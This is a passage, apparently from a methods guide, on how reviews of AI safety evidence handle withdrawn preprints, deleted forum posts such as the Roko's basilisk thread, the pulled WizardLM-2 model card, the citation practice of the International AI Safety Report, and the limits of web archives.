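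These alerts can miss preprints. A journal usually publishes a retraction as a separate notice that a database can list, but arXiv adds a version with a comment in the author's or administrators' own words. Rao and colleagues had to build software to classify those comments. Alerts also generally depend on matching an identifier such as a DOI, and a reference to a PDF on a personal website may not have one.

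Some preprint servers make withdrawals easier to detect than others. *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) explains that bioRxiv, a biology server, adds a "Withdrawn" watermark to the PDFs of all earlier versions and, since August 2023, puts "Withdrawn:" at the start of the title in the paper's record. Anyone who imports the record again or downloads an earlier version's PDF from the server will see the warning. bioRxiv may also withdraw a paper itself when an author's institution reports fraud or unethical behaviour. arXiv's help page describes a banner on the web pages of earlier versions, but no mark on their PDFs and no change to the title.

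A PDF downloaded before the withdrawal won't have the watermark, so a review team has to check its preprints by hand. For arXiv papers, the checks that reveal a newer version also reveal a withdrawal. The team has to keep repeating them because a withdrawal can come years later. In December 2022, Retraction Watch featured a mathematician who had withdrawn a preprint 24 years after first submitting it.

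### Removing the study from a review

When a study is withdrawn, the team first needs to find every claim that depended on it. Searching for the author's name is a start, but finds only direct citations. The two official documents contain several claims that depended on the paper to different degrees.

| Claim | Role of the paper | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists with the AI tool discovered 44% more materials. | The only source | Delete the claim. |
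| Three case studies show how AI is changing work. | One of the three | Change the number to two. |
| Studies disagree about which workers gain most. | The only study on one side | Delete the claim, or find other evidence for it. |
| High performers gain most from AI on complex tasks. | One of three sources | Check whether the other two are enough. |
| AI will probably increase inequality in the labour market. | Indirect support | Reconsider it after checking the claim above. |

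The last two claims are from Lagarde's speech and may still hold. Somebody would have to reread the studies on business and investing to check whether they support the whole claim, including the part about less productive workers who see no improvement.

A review can also depend on a withdrawn study without citing it. Suppose a later review of AI and jobs cites Lagarde's speech for the claim that high performers gain most. Its reference list would not include Toner-Rodgers, so software that checks the list for retractions would not find a problem. The reviewers would need to look at the evidence behind the speech. IDEAS lists two papers that cite the preprint, and reviewers who rely on either paper should check whether it used the preprint's result or only mentioned it.

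Next, the team removes the study and redoes any calculations that used it. Suppose a review takes a simple average of three studies that found productivity gains of 10%, 15% and 44%. If the 44% study is withdrawn, the average falls from 23% to 12.5%, so the review would have to change its headline figure as well as its reference list. Most medical reviews use weighted averages, so the change could be larger or smaller.

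The conclusion needs the same care when there is no number to recalculate. The revised congressional briefing kept its conclusion after losing the evidence for it. Its writer could have written a more modest one, such as "Both studies found larger gains for less experienced workers, but two studies cannot show whether this holds in other jobs."

Finally, the team publishes a correction that gives the date, the old claim, the reason for removing it and the effect on the conclusions. The Congressional Research Service covered the reason well, but a reader of version 2 cannot tell that the briefing once contained the 44% figure or that its summary had described a disagreement between studies. A fuller note might read:

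> On 20 May 2025 we corrected the version of 27 March, which reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. MIT has since stated that it has no confidence in the data, so we have removed the study and the claim that studies disagree about which workers gain most from AI.

A legislator's aide who had copied the 44% into a memo would recognise the figure in this note and know what to change. So that she sees the note, the team should send it to the people who received the original review and put it at the top of the new version.

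## Sources taken down: a LessWrong thread and the WizardLM-2 model card

After arXiv withdraws a paper, readers can usually still open its earlier versions, but forums and sites for sharing AI models don't guarantee this access. An author or moderator can take down a text that a review has cited, and readers may never learn who did it or why.

### Editing and removal on the forums

LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his writing drew in many readers interested in AI safety. The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, whose posts appear automatically on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Until recently, the EA Forum ran on the same code as LessWrong with different settings (Etherington,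 2026, *EA Forum Update*).

| Action | Who can take it | What readers find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a post | The author or a moderator | The new text, usually with no way to see the old one |
| Return a post to draft | The author or a moderator | A message that they can't open the page |
| Delete a comment | A moderator, or the author of the post above it | Sometimes a public notice with a reason |
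| Delete a whole thread of comments "without a trace" | A moderator, or the author of the post above it | Nothing |

Authors need enough karma, the score a user earns from other people's votes, to delete comments under their posts. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the threshold is 50 points for posts in the personal blog section and 2,000 for posts on the front page. A developer's comment under *How to use the Forum* refers EA Forum users to the same FAQ.

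If a review cites a critical comment as the best reply to a post, the post's author may therefore be able to delete the review's evidence. LessWrong automatically sends the commenter a private message with the deleted text, so a reviewer can try asking the commenter for it.

Moderators can also edit posts, mostly to repair formatting, and they leave a comment when they do. They return a post to its author's drafts only in cases the FAQ calls exceptionally severe.

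Readers may not notice an edit. In *How to see the last update date of a post*, a member of the LessWrong team explains that a post's page shows its history only if an administrator has marked a new version as a "major revision". A reviewer can check whether a post has the small history icon beside its date. The site also stores versions of ordinary posts, which a program can request but the page doesn't display. The team member offered to open the history of particular posts on request. *New versions of posts in "Map and Territory"* announces that LessWrong had planned to add version numbers and links that would always open the text as it stood when someone made the link.

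The date on a post doesn't show which version of its text is on the page either. LessWrong published its FAQ on 14 June 2019, and the opening paragraph still describes the FAQ as the first version, but a later passage gives a subscriber count for January 2025.

The discussion *What happened to the "Women and Effective Altruism" post?* records what EA Forum readers saw after a post that was not about AI was taken down. Its author felt that the responses had been mob-like and asked for its removal, and a moderator returned it to draft. Visitors then saw the message "Sorry, you don't have access to this page", which led some to suspect censorship. About a day after a user complained, the developers added to the message that this usually means the post's author has deleted it.

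The comments disappeared from the page along with the post, but each one remained on its writer's profile. GreaterWrong, a website that mirrors both forums, still showed them together. The Internet Archive also had a copy of the page, but many comments were collapsed, and one reader had to read them in the page's source code.

The author republished the post on her own website with a note that the forum had "heavily downvoted" it. The archived page was the only other record readers had of the post's reception. It showed a net score of 64 from more than 200 votes, so the post had been divisive but had more support than her note suggested.

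Deleted text often stays on a forum's servers. *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, an April 2026 post by a LessWrong administrator, lists deleted comments and draft revisions of published posts among the data the site holds. With rare exceptions, users can't have their data erased, so the administrators may be able to confirm what a missing comment contained, if they are willing to look.

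A post's Alignment Forum and LessWrong pages aren't independent copies, because one team runs both sites. The EA Forum has begun moving to new code, so its messages and menus may no longer match older descriptions. Etherington lists the post page among the first to switch in June 2026.

### The 2010 thread on Roko's basilisk

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment now known as Roko's basilisk. In it, a powerful future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. Yudkowsky replied angrily in the comments, deleted the post and banned discussion of the topic for several years.

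Reviewers studying how AI safety researchers handle ideas they consider dangerous might well cite the post, and would then need to know what it contained. It would be of little use in a review of technical risks because it isn't evidence of how AI systems behave.

According to LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's Basilisk*, the ban followed from a general policy against spreading potential information hazards, which are ideas that could cause harm if more people knew them. The ban backfired because outside websites began to spread the story. Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko.

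Moderators of a Reddit forum deleted another of his comments on the subject, along with most of the replies, according to a commenter on LessWrong's *Today's xkcd*. Someone had copied the deleted text to a pastebin, a site for sharing plain text, and the moderators later restored the main comment.

RationalWiki, whose writers are critical of LessWrong, has a copy of Roko's post. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reports that the Internet Archive also has the deleted discussions. The blog post's account of the ban repeats a sentence from LessWrong's wiki word for word, so a review that cited both the blog post and the wiki for Yudkowsky's motive would have only one source, the site he founded.

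A journal article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, cites a deleted LessWrong post well. Its reference includes the author (Roko), the year (2010), a note that LessWrong deleted the post, and a link to RationalWiki's copy. Readers can see which copy the article relied on, but they still have to trust that RationalWiki copied the post faithfully unless they compare it with an archived page.

Other accounts paraphrase the post and leave out details. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes an all-powerful AI that might punish us "for eternity" if we don't help it into existence. A passage quoted in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* refers instead to punishment by humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The idea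 was disturbing largely because the AI that threatened people was supposed to be on their side.

IFLScience attributes the whole passage to Yudkowsky, including a remark that someone at his institute had suffered "terrible nightmares" over the idea. But the passage then switches abruptly to "I don't usually talk like this", and the earlier sentences appear to be Roko's, quoted by Yudkowsky before he answered them. If so, a reviewer who relied on the article would attribute Roko's claim about the institute's staff to Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder. Someone with a copy of the thread could quickly check this.

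People also treated the removal as evidence. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argues that the main reason people believed LessWrong's users were terrified of the idea was that Yudkowsky had deleted the post and banned the topic. Users couldn't discuss it on the site, so they had little chance to correct the story, and writers at RationalWiki, Slate and elsewhere pieced it together from "rumors and partly-understood forum logs". This account isn't neutral, since it defends LessWrong's users, but it is more credible because it puts much of the blame on the site's own moderation.

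Even the reference pages on the affair disagree or change. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* gives the length of the ban as over five years, while LessWrong's wiki gives it as "several". Two copies of LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* page also word the case against the thought experiment differently. In one, it is "not clear" that an AI could blackmail people who reason in certain ways, while in the other, the argument for blackmail doesn't follow. A reviewer who quotes either copy needs to save it.

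### Microsoft's missing model

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, in April 2024 and removed it within hours. The WizardLM team had announced three models on Hugging Face. It shared the weights (the numbers needed to run a model) for the largest and smallest, and promised the third within days. In the announcement, the team described the largest as the best open-source model in its internal evaluation on highly complex tasks.

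A user then pointed out that the weights had disappeared about 20 minutes earlier and asked whether the team planned to restore them or move them elsewhere. The team apologised, said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for harmful output, and promised to re-release the models as soon as possible. Android Authority reproduces the same apology from X, dated 16 April. About ten months later, the team's list of Hugging Face posts included one announcing a new paper but none announcing a re-release.

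Accounts of the release date differ by a day. OctoAI, which hosted the model, puts the announcement on Monday in its post *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* puts the release on Tuesday. Time zones might explain the difference, which hardly matters for a claim about the model's safety.

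Most of what a reviewer would have cited disappeared when Microsoft removed WizardLM-2. Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reports that links returned errors and that the model was missing from Microsoft's official collections. On Hugging Face, a model card is normally a text file in the same project as the weights, so deleting the project also deletes the card. Slashdot reported that the researchers' blog post about the model was gone too.

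The weights spread quickly. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment. The team had released the two models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and share them, so the people who re-uploaded them could argue they had permission.

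Someone who re-uploads a model can copy the original card, rewrite it or leave it out, and a reader who has never seen the original can't tell a copied card from a rewritten one. The team's posts on Hugging Face are better evidence for the claims they contain, including the licences and the result of the internal evaluation, but they can't support a claim about a passage that appeared only in the card.

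A review that gives the reason for the removal also has to attribute it to the WizardLM-2 team. The team said it had not completed a required toxicity test, and the news reports mostly repeat that explanation. The report on Slashdot adds, citing an unnamed employee, that a Deployment Safety Board at Microsoft must approve models before publication. These accounts don't support the claim that Microsoft withdrew a toxic model, because they describe a missed test rather than a failed one.

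OctoAI kept its hosted copy available and ran its own toxicity test. It had a commercial interest in the result. It offered the model under a different name, "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", and planned to keep changing which model that name led to, so that customers would always get the best version. Two researchers who tested "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" a month apart might have tested different models, so they would need to know which model OctoAI was running on each day to compare their results.

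### Links to "main" and links to a commit

Hugging Face stores models with Git, a system that records each saved state of a project as a commit with its own identifier. "Main" is a label that normally points to the newest commit and moves when the owner adds another.

Suppose a reviewer cites a model card that reports no toxicity test, and the owner adds a test result the next week. A link to "main" now opens a card that contradicts the review, while a link with the old commit identifier still opens the card the reviewer read. If the owner then deletes the project, both links fail, because its saved versions are deleted with it.

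| What the reviewer recorded | After the owner edits the card | After the owner deletes the project |
|---|---|---|
| A link to "main" | Opens the new card | Fails |
| A link with a commit identifier | Opens the cited card | Fails |
| A hash of the card | Shows that the card has changed | Can confirm that a copy found elsewhere is identical |
| A saved copy of the card | Still has the cited text | Still has the cited text |

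A commit identifier also can't reliably match a re-uploaded model with the original. Git calculates the identifier from the project's history as well as its files, so the same files uploaded by someone else normally get a new one. A file's hash doesn't change when the file is re-uploaded, so a reviewer who had recorded the hashes of WizardLM-2's weights could have recognised an exact copy under any name. This method fails if someone has converted the weights into a smaller format, which changes the files and may change how the model behaves.

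### Whether to cite a text its author removed

Someone who deletes a post may have good reasons for not wanting a review to preserve it. The woman who wrote the removed EA Forum post had a full-time job, couldn't answer everyone, and felt increasingly unsafe because she had written under her own name. In *Why I will not be participating in the Draft Amnesty*, a user objects that people can't delete their EA Forum posts, and gives the example of a malaria expert who has promoted LGBT inclusion online. A post that was safe to write at home could put the expert at risk on a work trip to a country hostile to gay people, and the expert can't foresee every future trip when writing it.

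Copies kept for research can preserve material that someone meant to delete, even if nobody intends harm. *On TheoryOfReddit* discusses Pushshift, an outside collection of Reddit data that researchers and moderators used. Pushshift kept posts that users had deleted unless they opted out separately, and it was slow to act on their requests. People also used it specifically to find deleted messages. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include freedom of expression and some research and archiving. A review team can't assume that an exception covers every forum post it has saved.

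Readers also have a strong case, because if a government bases a rule partly on a forum post, the people affected should be able to check what the post contained. Otherwise, an author could make an influential claim and delete it when someone finds a mistake, while the review's conclusion remains unchanged. Deletion can also remove other people's work. One commenter on the EA Forum removal objected that people had put time into thoughtful replies, and suggested blanking the post but keeping the discussion. The LessWrong administrator similarly argues that requests to delete data often burden others.

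How much weight each side deserves depends on who wrote the text and what the review needs from it. WizardLM-2's card was a company team's description of a product, so there is little personal privacy to protect, and a reviewer can quote a saved copy openly without sharing the untested model. A worried employee's pseudonymous post calls for more privacy, particularly if the review needs only the argument and not the employee's words. Keeping Roko's post secret would achieve little now, because copies have circulated for years. Roko came to regret the post, according to IFLScience, but a reviewer who refused to use the copies would have to rely on worse paraphrases.

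In harder cases, a review team can keep a sealed copy and show it only to auditors who agree to protect the author. Printing the copy's hash in the review would let an auditor confirm that the team hadn't changed the text since publication. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, and the team would still hold personal data that it must keep secure and might have to erase.

Paraphrasing makes the author harder to find, since someone could search for an exact quotation and reach a mirror that shows the username. However, paraphrase is a poor choice when the claim depends on wording, as the accounts of Roko's post show. It also doesn't help readers check the source unless the team keeps a sealed copy.

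The team can also write to the author, who may explain the removal, agree to a citation without a name, or point to another copy. In the EA Forum case, the author had put the post on her own website, so a reviewer could have cited a version she was happy to make public. But authors may not reply, and they may describe their old posts too kindly or too harshly. If the author objects, the team can look for another source for the claim. If it finds none and the claim is important enough to keep, the review might read:

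> A forum user argued in May 2025 that the test overstated the model's abilities. The user has since removed the post. We have paraphrased it to protect the user's identity, and auditors can ask to see our copy.

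## How the International AI Safety Report cites its sources

The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report* includes system cards, model cards on Hugging Face, METR's work on time horizons and many preprints. Any of these can change after being cited, so how well a reader can check a claim depends on how precisely the citation identifies the version used.

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The UK, which hosted the summit, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for the first edition. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full edition on 29 January 2025.

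Two shorter Key Updates followed. The first covered new evidence on what AI systems can do and the risks they pose. It came out in October 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered safeguards and risk management and came out in November, also under the title *International AI Safety Report*. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

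### What the writers may cite

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles for the first edition. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite work that hasn't been peer-reviewed, but they should be "rigorous in citing only high-quality sources". They should also acknowledge the limits of the evidence where relevant, and be open about their sources and the contributors' interests. The principles don't define "high-quality" or mention versions, access dates or saved copies.

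A stricter rule would have had a drawback. In a summary of an expert discussion, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) pointed out that emphasizing peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which leading companies hold privately.

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. The asterisk also appears in the body of the report, so a policymaker can see that a claim rests on a company's work without checking the reference list. However, a paper with 40% of its authors at a company gets no asterisk, and the asterisk doesn't show who funded the work.

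The writers also seem to have applied the rule unevenly. They cite the research behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's reasoning model, once as a preprint (reference 167) and once as an article in *Nature* (reference 270). Only the preprint has an asterisk. The reference to the article names all 16 of the people listed first on the preprint, so it is hard to see why only the preprint would count as a company paper.

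The report has no similar mark for unreviewed work. Readers can often recognise a preprint because the reference names arXiv, but reference 100 lists a paper on AI assistants as a Google DeepMind publication, and only the link shows that it is on arXiv. Reference 160 names the proceedings of a major conference but links to the arXiv copy. If the two texts differ, a reader who follows the link may not find the one the conference accepted.

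Bengio and colleagues write that their analysis draws on evidence published before December 2025, but at least four references have later dates. One, a technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, has an arXiv number from December 2025, and the other three are dated 2026. Some of these dates are easy to explain, since journals often put articles online months before the issue they belong to, and the OECD developed its 2026 paper on AI scenarios with the safety report's writers. The DeepSeek report appears in a table of example systems, where it may not count as evidence. Still, a citation in the International AI Safety Report doesn't show that the source was public before December 2025.

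The cut-off also applies to the date a source was published, not the date the writers read it, so a web page published in March 2025 could have changed several times before they opened it.

Under the principles, the Chair and the secretariat try to resolve disagreements before publication by seeking consensus among the members of the advisory panel. If they fail, the Chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. But the principles have no procedure for errors found after publication, or for a cited study that its publisher later retracts. The 2026 edition gives an email address for enquiries.

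It isn't clear whether these principles applied to the 2026 edition. They were supposed to be reviewed and updated before any further report, and the procedures cover only the two iterations of the first one. The UK government page that links to them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), was last updated in July 2025. Its update log has two entries, one for first publication and one for a new list of panel members. But the page went up in February 2024 and now mentions the January 2025 edition, so somebody has also edited its text without logging the change.

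### Every tenth reference

A small sample of 40 references, every tenth one from 10 to 400, shows how much the 2026 reference list helps a reader whose link has died or changed. To repeat the count, a reader can record the DOI if the link contains one, and otherwise the arXiv number if there is one. A version number counts only if it identifies a version of the cited document. For example, reference 10 is a model card for "Mistral-Small-3.1", but 3.1 doesn't count because it is the version of the model rather than the card.

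None of the 40 references gives a version number, an access date or an archived copy. Their identifiers vary with the kind of source.

| Where the link leads | References | DOI | arXiv number without a DOI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint servers | 17 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Journals and conference proceedings | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Company documents and other web sources | 13 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 16 | 9 | 15 |

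Of the 40 sources, 25 have an identifier that should keep leading to the work if its address changes. For preprints, a reader also needs to know which version the report cited. Thirteen of the 17 preprints are on arXiv, and all 13 links open the newest version. The reader can at least work out from the submission history which versions were available before the report came out.

The 12 web sources with neither identifier give a reader much less to work with. Four come from AI companies: the Mistral card, a Google model card for the video generator Veo 3, an Anthropic study of how educators use its models, and an OpenAI page about a computer-using agent. The Mistral link has no commit identifier, so it opens the current version of the card. The reference for the OpenAI page gives only the year, 2025. If OpenAI has since edited the page, a reader searching a web archive would have to compare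 captures from many months without knowing which version the writers saw.

Reference 210, "Data on Frontier AI Data Centers", is a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. A dataset like this is useful partly because it changes as new data centres open and estimates improve. But a figure the report's writers took from it in 2025 may no longer be there, and readers can't tell from the reference which day's data they used.

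These counts apply only to the 40 references in the sample, and the full list has more than 500. The sample missed references 137 and 357, which are papers on PsyArXiv, a psychology preprint server, and have DOIs ending in "v1" and "v5". If these were the only two of the first 400 references with version numbers, a random sample of 40 would miss both about 81% of the time. The version numbers probably come from the way PsyArXiv writes its DOIs, since the report cites nearby arXiv papers without them.

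The reference numbers could also change. The sample comes from the arXiv text of the 2026 edition. If a corrected text added one reference near the start, every later number would go up by one, and a reader who repeated the count would get a different set of 40 sources.

### One arXiv number with two titles

References 463 and 518 link to the same arXiv number without a version number, so the links don't show which version each reference cites. Reference 463 is *HonestCyberEval*, from 2025. Reference 518 is *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security*, from 2024, and lists an additional author.

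The researchers most likely revised and renamed their paper, as İlter did with *The 17% Gap*. If so, the report cites two versions of one paper as separate works, and both links open the same text. A reader looking for the 2024 results would find the newer version and might conclude that the report's writers had made a mistake. Alternatively, one of the links may be wrong. If the references had included "version 1" and "version 2", the reader could have quickly checked which explanation was right.

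Some web addresses happen to include a document's date. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (reference 197) is a file with "20241205" in its name, presumably for 5 December 2024, while the file name of the GPT-5 card (reference 7) has no date. OpenAI could replace either file without changing its address, but a reader who found text from 2025 in the o1 file would at least have reason to suspect that it had been replaced.

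### The report's own change of address

Reference 50 in the 2026 edition is the 2025 edition, and it links to the UK government's page for it. The UK government has added a notice at the top that begins "This publication was withdrawn". According to the notice, the report has moved to its own website, where updates and future editions will appear.

Here "withdrawn" means that the report was moved. Nobody has disowned the report or expressed doubts about its data, and the page still lists it along with translations of its summary in five languages. By contrast, arXiv's administrators withdrew the Toner-Rodgers paper citing concerns about its data. Software that searches cited pages for the word "withdrawn" would flag both, so somebody has to read the notice before deciding how to handle the citation. For the 2025 edition, a reviewer can keep the claim and update the link.

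The citation that Bengio and colleagues suggest for the 2026 edition links to the new address, the front page of the report's website. Since later editions will appear on the same site, a reader who follows that link in 2028 will probably find a newer report first and have to look for the 2026 one.

The suggested citation also includes a series number from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), DSIT 2026/001. The Second Key Update is DSIT 2025/042. Readers can use these numbers to tell the documents apart wherever they find them, including on arXiv, but the numbers may not distinguish a corrected file from the original. A reviewer could therefore give both the series number and the version number of the arXiv copy.

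Titles are less reliable. The 2024 principles call the project the "International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety". The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) uses the current name in its heading but opens with "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI". Someone compiling a bibliography from these pages could easily list the same report three times.

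The report's contents have also changed. In November 2025, the Second Key Update reported that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks. The 2026 edition also gives the number 12, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. A company that wrote its framework in 2024 and did not update it in 2025 would count towards the first figure but not the second. A reviewer who updates the citation without comparing the wording could therefore cite the 2026 edition for a claim it doesn't make.

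Other claims have disappeared because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. The absence of last year's passage on copyright, for example, doesn't mean that the writers changed their minds. Readers who need that passage have to consult the 2025 text, but the government's page for it opens with a notice that it was "withdrawn".

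### Two other reviews

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The United Nations published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. The report has separate ISBNs for its print and PDF editions, which identify it as the DSIT number identifies Bengio's report. Agenda Digitale, an Italian technology site, hosts a copy. A reader can use the ISBN to confirm which publication it is, but not to check whether anyone has altered the file or whether the panel has issued a newer version.

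The panel plans to update the report "progressively throughout the year" and to publish briefs on particular themes. It describes the contents as the best available evidence at the time of publication. Unlike Bengio and colleagues, it doesn't give an earlier cut-off in that description. If the July text and a later update have the same title, anyone who cites the report will need to give the date of the version they used.

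Both reports number their references in the main text but not in the executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read. The United Nations summary cites "one study", without naming it, for the finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The finding sounds like METR's, and METR revised its estimates in March 2026, so it matters which figures the panel used. Similarly, the International AI Safety Report states in its summary that an AI agent found 77% of the software vulnerabilities in "one competition". To learn which competition, readers have to find the claim in the section on cyberattacks and follow its reference.

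A reader who finds the cited document still has to find the passage that supports the claim. The 2026 report's reference list gives page ranges for many articles, but these cover the whole article. System cards can run to more than a hundred pages, so finding one test result may take some time. If readers don't find it, they can't easily tell whether they missed it or the developer removed it.

The AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from earlier classifications, comes closer to what a reader needs. Its researchers, based largely at MIT, published the database behind their review as a spreadsheet that lists each risk with its source, a quotation and a page number. A reader can compare the quotation with the source. If the source has changed, she still has the words the researchers relied on and can search for them in an archived copy.

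Quoting each source is easier for the repository than for a report like the *International AI Safety Report*. The repository's researchers were extracting only descriptions of risks from a limited set of documents. A sentence in the report may combine five sources, and a quotation from each would make the reference list several times longer. The writers could put the quotations in a separate file, perhaps starting with the company documents and web pages that have no persistent identifier.

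A public spreadsheet can also change after someone cites it. The repository's researchers have added new documents since 2024, so a count of the risks in the database is correct only for the day it was made.

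## What web archives can prove, and where they fail

None of the 40 references sampled from the *International AI Safety Report* links to an archived copy. An archived copy of a page like OpenAI's on its computer-using agent, made the week the writers read it, would show readers the text the writers most likely used. How much an archived copy can prove depends on how the archive made it and what has happened to it since.

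### How an archive captures a page

A capture begins when a user submits an address or the archive's crawler reaches it by following links. The archive's program requests the page from the website's server, much as a browser would. The server replies with a status code, technical details and the page's code. The page's code usually refers to other files, such as images and scripts, which the program also requests.

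A web archive stores each server reply with its web address and the time of capture, often in WARC, a standard file format. When a reader opens the capture, playback software reassembles the page from the stored files, which may date from different days. If the crawler saved the text on 3 March but missed a chart and first saved it on 10 June, the reader may see the March text beside the June chart.

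Suppose the Wayback Machine captured the page of the invented developer Larkfield AI at 10:15 on 3 March 2026, when the page still included the promise not to release a model that fails a safety test. The capture would show that the archive received that sentence from that address at that time. The committee researcher who found the weaker sentence in September would know that the reviewer had not made up the stronger one.

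She couldn't tell from the capture who wrote the sentence or whether anyone senior at Larkfield had approved it. She also couldn't be sure that other visitors saw it. Some websites show different text in different countries, to users who have logged in, or to a random half of their visitors as a test. Some also treat crawlers differently from people.

A second capture at 17:40 with the weaker sentence would show that Larkfield changed the page in between. But if both captures had the stronger sentence, Larkfield could still have changed the page at noon and changed it back at three. Jones and colleagues had to assume that no such change had happened between their matching captures.

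Readers can also easily mistake the date of a page's first capture for the date it went online. A page first captured in June may have been online since January, and a page with no captures may have been online for years.

Reviewers also need to check that they have saved the right file. Archives store a PDF under its own address, separately from the page that links to it. Someone who saved only OpenAI's web page for the GPT-4.5 system card would not have the disputed sentence.

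### WebCite, an archive built for citations

Gunther Eysenbach conceived WebCite in 1997 to preserve web pages that scholars cite. An author submitted a page's address, and WebCite saved a copy and provided a link for the reference list. By 2008, more than 200 journals routinely used it.

*Twenty-Five Shades of Greycite* (Lord and Marshall, 2013) describes software that checked whether the Internet Archive, the UK Web Archive or WebCite had a copy of a blog post. Lord and Marshall saw such a copy as a "third-party stamp" showing that the post had been available since the stated time. If the author later changed the post, readers could compare it with the copy. Of the three archives, only WebCite would save a page on request, so the software submitted posts there automatically.

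In 2013, WebCite tried to raise $22,500 to keep running beyond the end of the year. It stopped accepting new pages in July 2019. From about 29 October 2021 until 24 June 2023, readers could open its main page but none of the archived copies. The copies have since come back, but the site is still often offline.

For those 20 months, a reader who followed a WebCite link would have found nothing, although the copy still existed. If the author had also printed the page's original address and the date, the reader could have looked for a capture elsewhere. WebCite's short link doesn't contain the original address, so a reader with only that link would have had little to search for.

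The Wayback Machine is much larger and works differently. Its crawlers have been collecting pages since 1996, and users also save pages the crawlers have missed, according to SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine*. A reviewer who forgot to save a page may therefore still find a capture, though not necessarily from the right day.

Perma.cc is closer to WebCite. It saves a page only when a user with an account asks. It keeps a file of the page and a screenshot, which still shows what the page looked like if the file does not play back correctly. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab launched Perma.cc in 2013, after studies had found many dead links in court opinions and academic articles. The lab runs it with a network of academic and government libraries.

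| Archive | How it gets pages | Main weakness for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| WebCite | Users submitted them. | It takes no new pages and is often offline. |
| Wayback Machine | Crawlers find them, and users submit them. | Site owners can block its crawlers or ask for captures to come down. |
| Perma.cc | Users with an account submit them. | It has only the pages that someone remembered to save. |
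| archive.today | Users submit them. | Its anonymous operator has apparently altered captures. |

A cyberattack in 2024 put the Wayback Machine out of action for weeks, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing*.

### Websites that keep the Internet Archive out

Some publishers now block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will take articles from it without paying. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) reports an analysis of robots.txt files, in which websites tell crawlers what not to visit. In January 2026, 241 news sites disallowed at least one crawler that Nieman Lab associated with the Internet Archive. By May, 382 sites did, including 342 local ones.

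The real increase may be smaller than 141 sites. For the May count, Nieman Lab added more crawler names and looked up some robots.txt files itself, so some of those sites may already have had the restriction in January. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that the service doesn't use one of the crawler names on the list. But a count of robots.txt files misses other kinds of restriction. The Guardian, for example, lets the crawlers in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's interface, according to a Wired report quoted in The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger*.

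It is unclear how much AI companies have used the archive. No publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine, and the newspaper group Advance Local began blocking in August 2025 without evidence that this had happened. Forbes, also quoted in The Week, reports evidence that developers have used the Wayback Machine to train language models. Both accounts could be right, because publishers may not know what is in the training data. Publishers don't seem to object to the archive's own work. In Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), the Guardian's head of licensing describes the Internet Archive as "good citizens" and the problem as one of unintended consequences.

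Reviews of AI safety evidence cite more company pages and preprints than news articles, so these restrictions affect only some of their sources. But news reports are sometimes the best evidence that a company or agency changed something. Both accounts of the FTC's deleted AI posts relied on reporting by Wired, which now disallows the Internet Archive's crawlers. Graham notes in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that Reddit, where Yudkowsky gave his later account of the Roko affair, is also limiting access.

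The Internet Archive added protections after waves of automated traffic, and these sometimes block real people by mistake, according to its *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (September 2026). A blocked reader sees error 429, meaning "too many requests". The capture may still be intact, so the reader should try again later before reporting it missing. Software that checks a review's archive links could wrongly report hundreds of captures as missing for the same reason.

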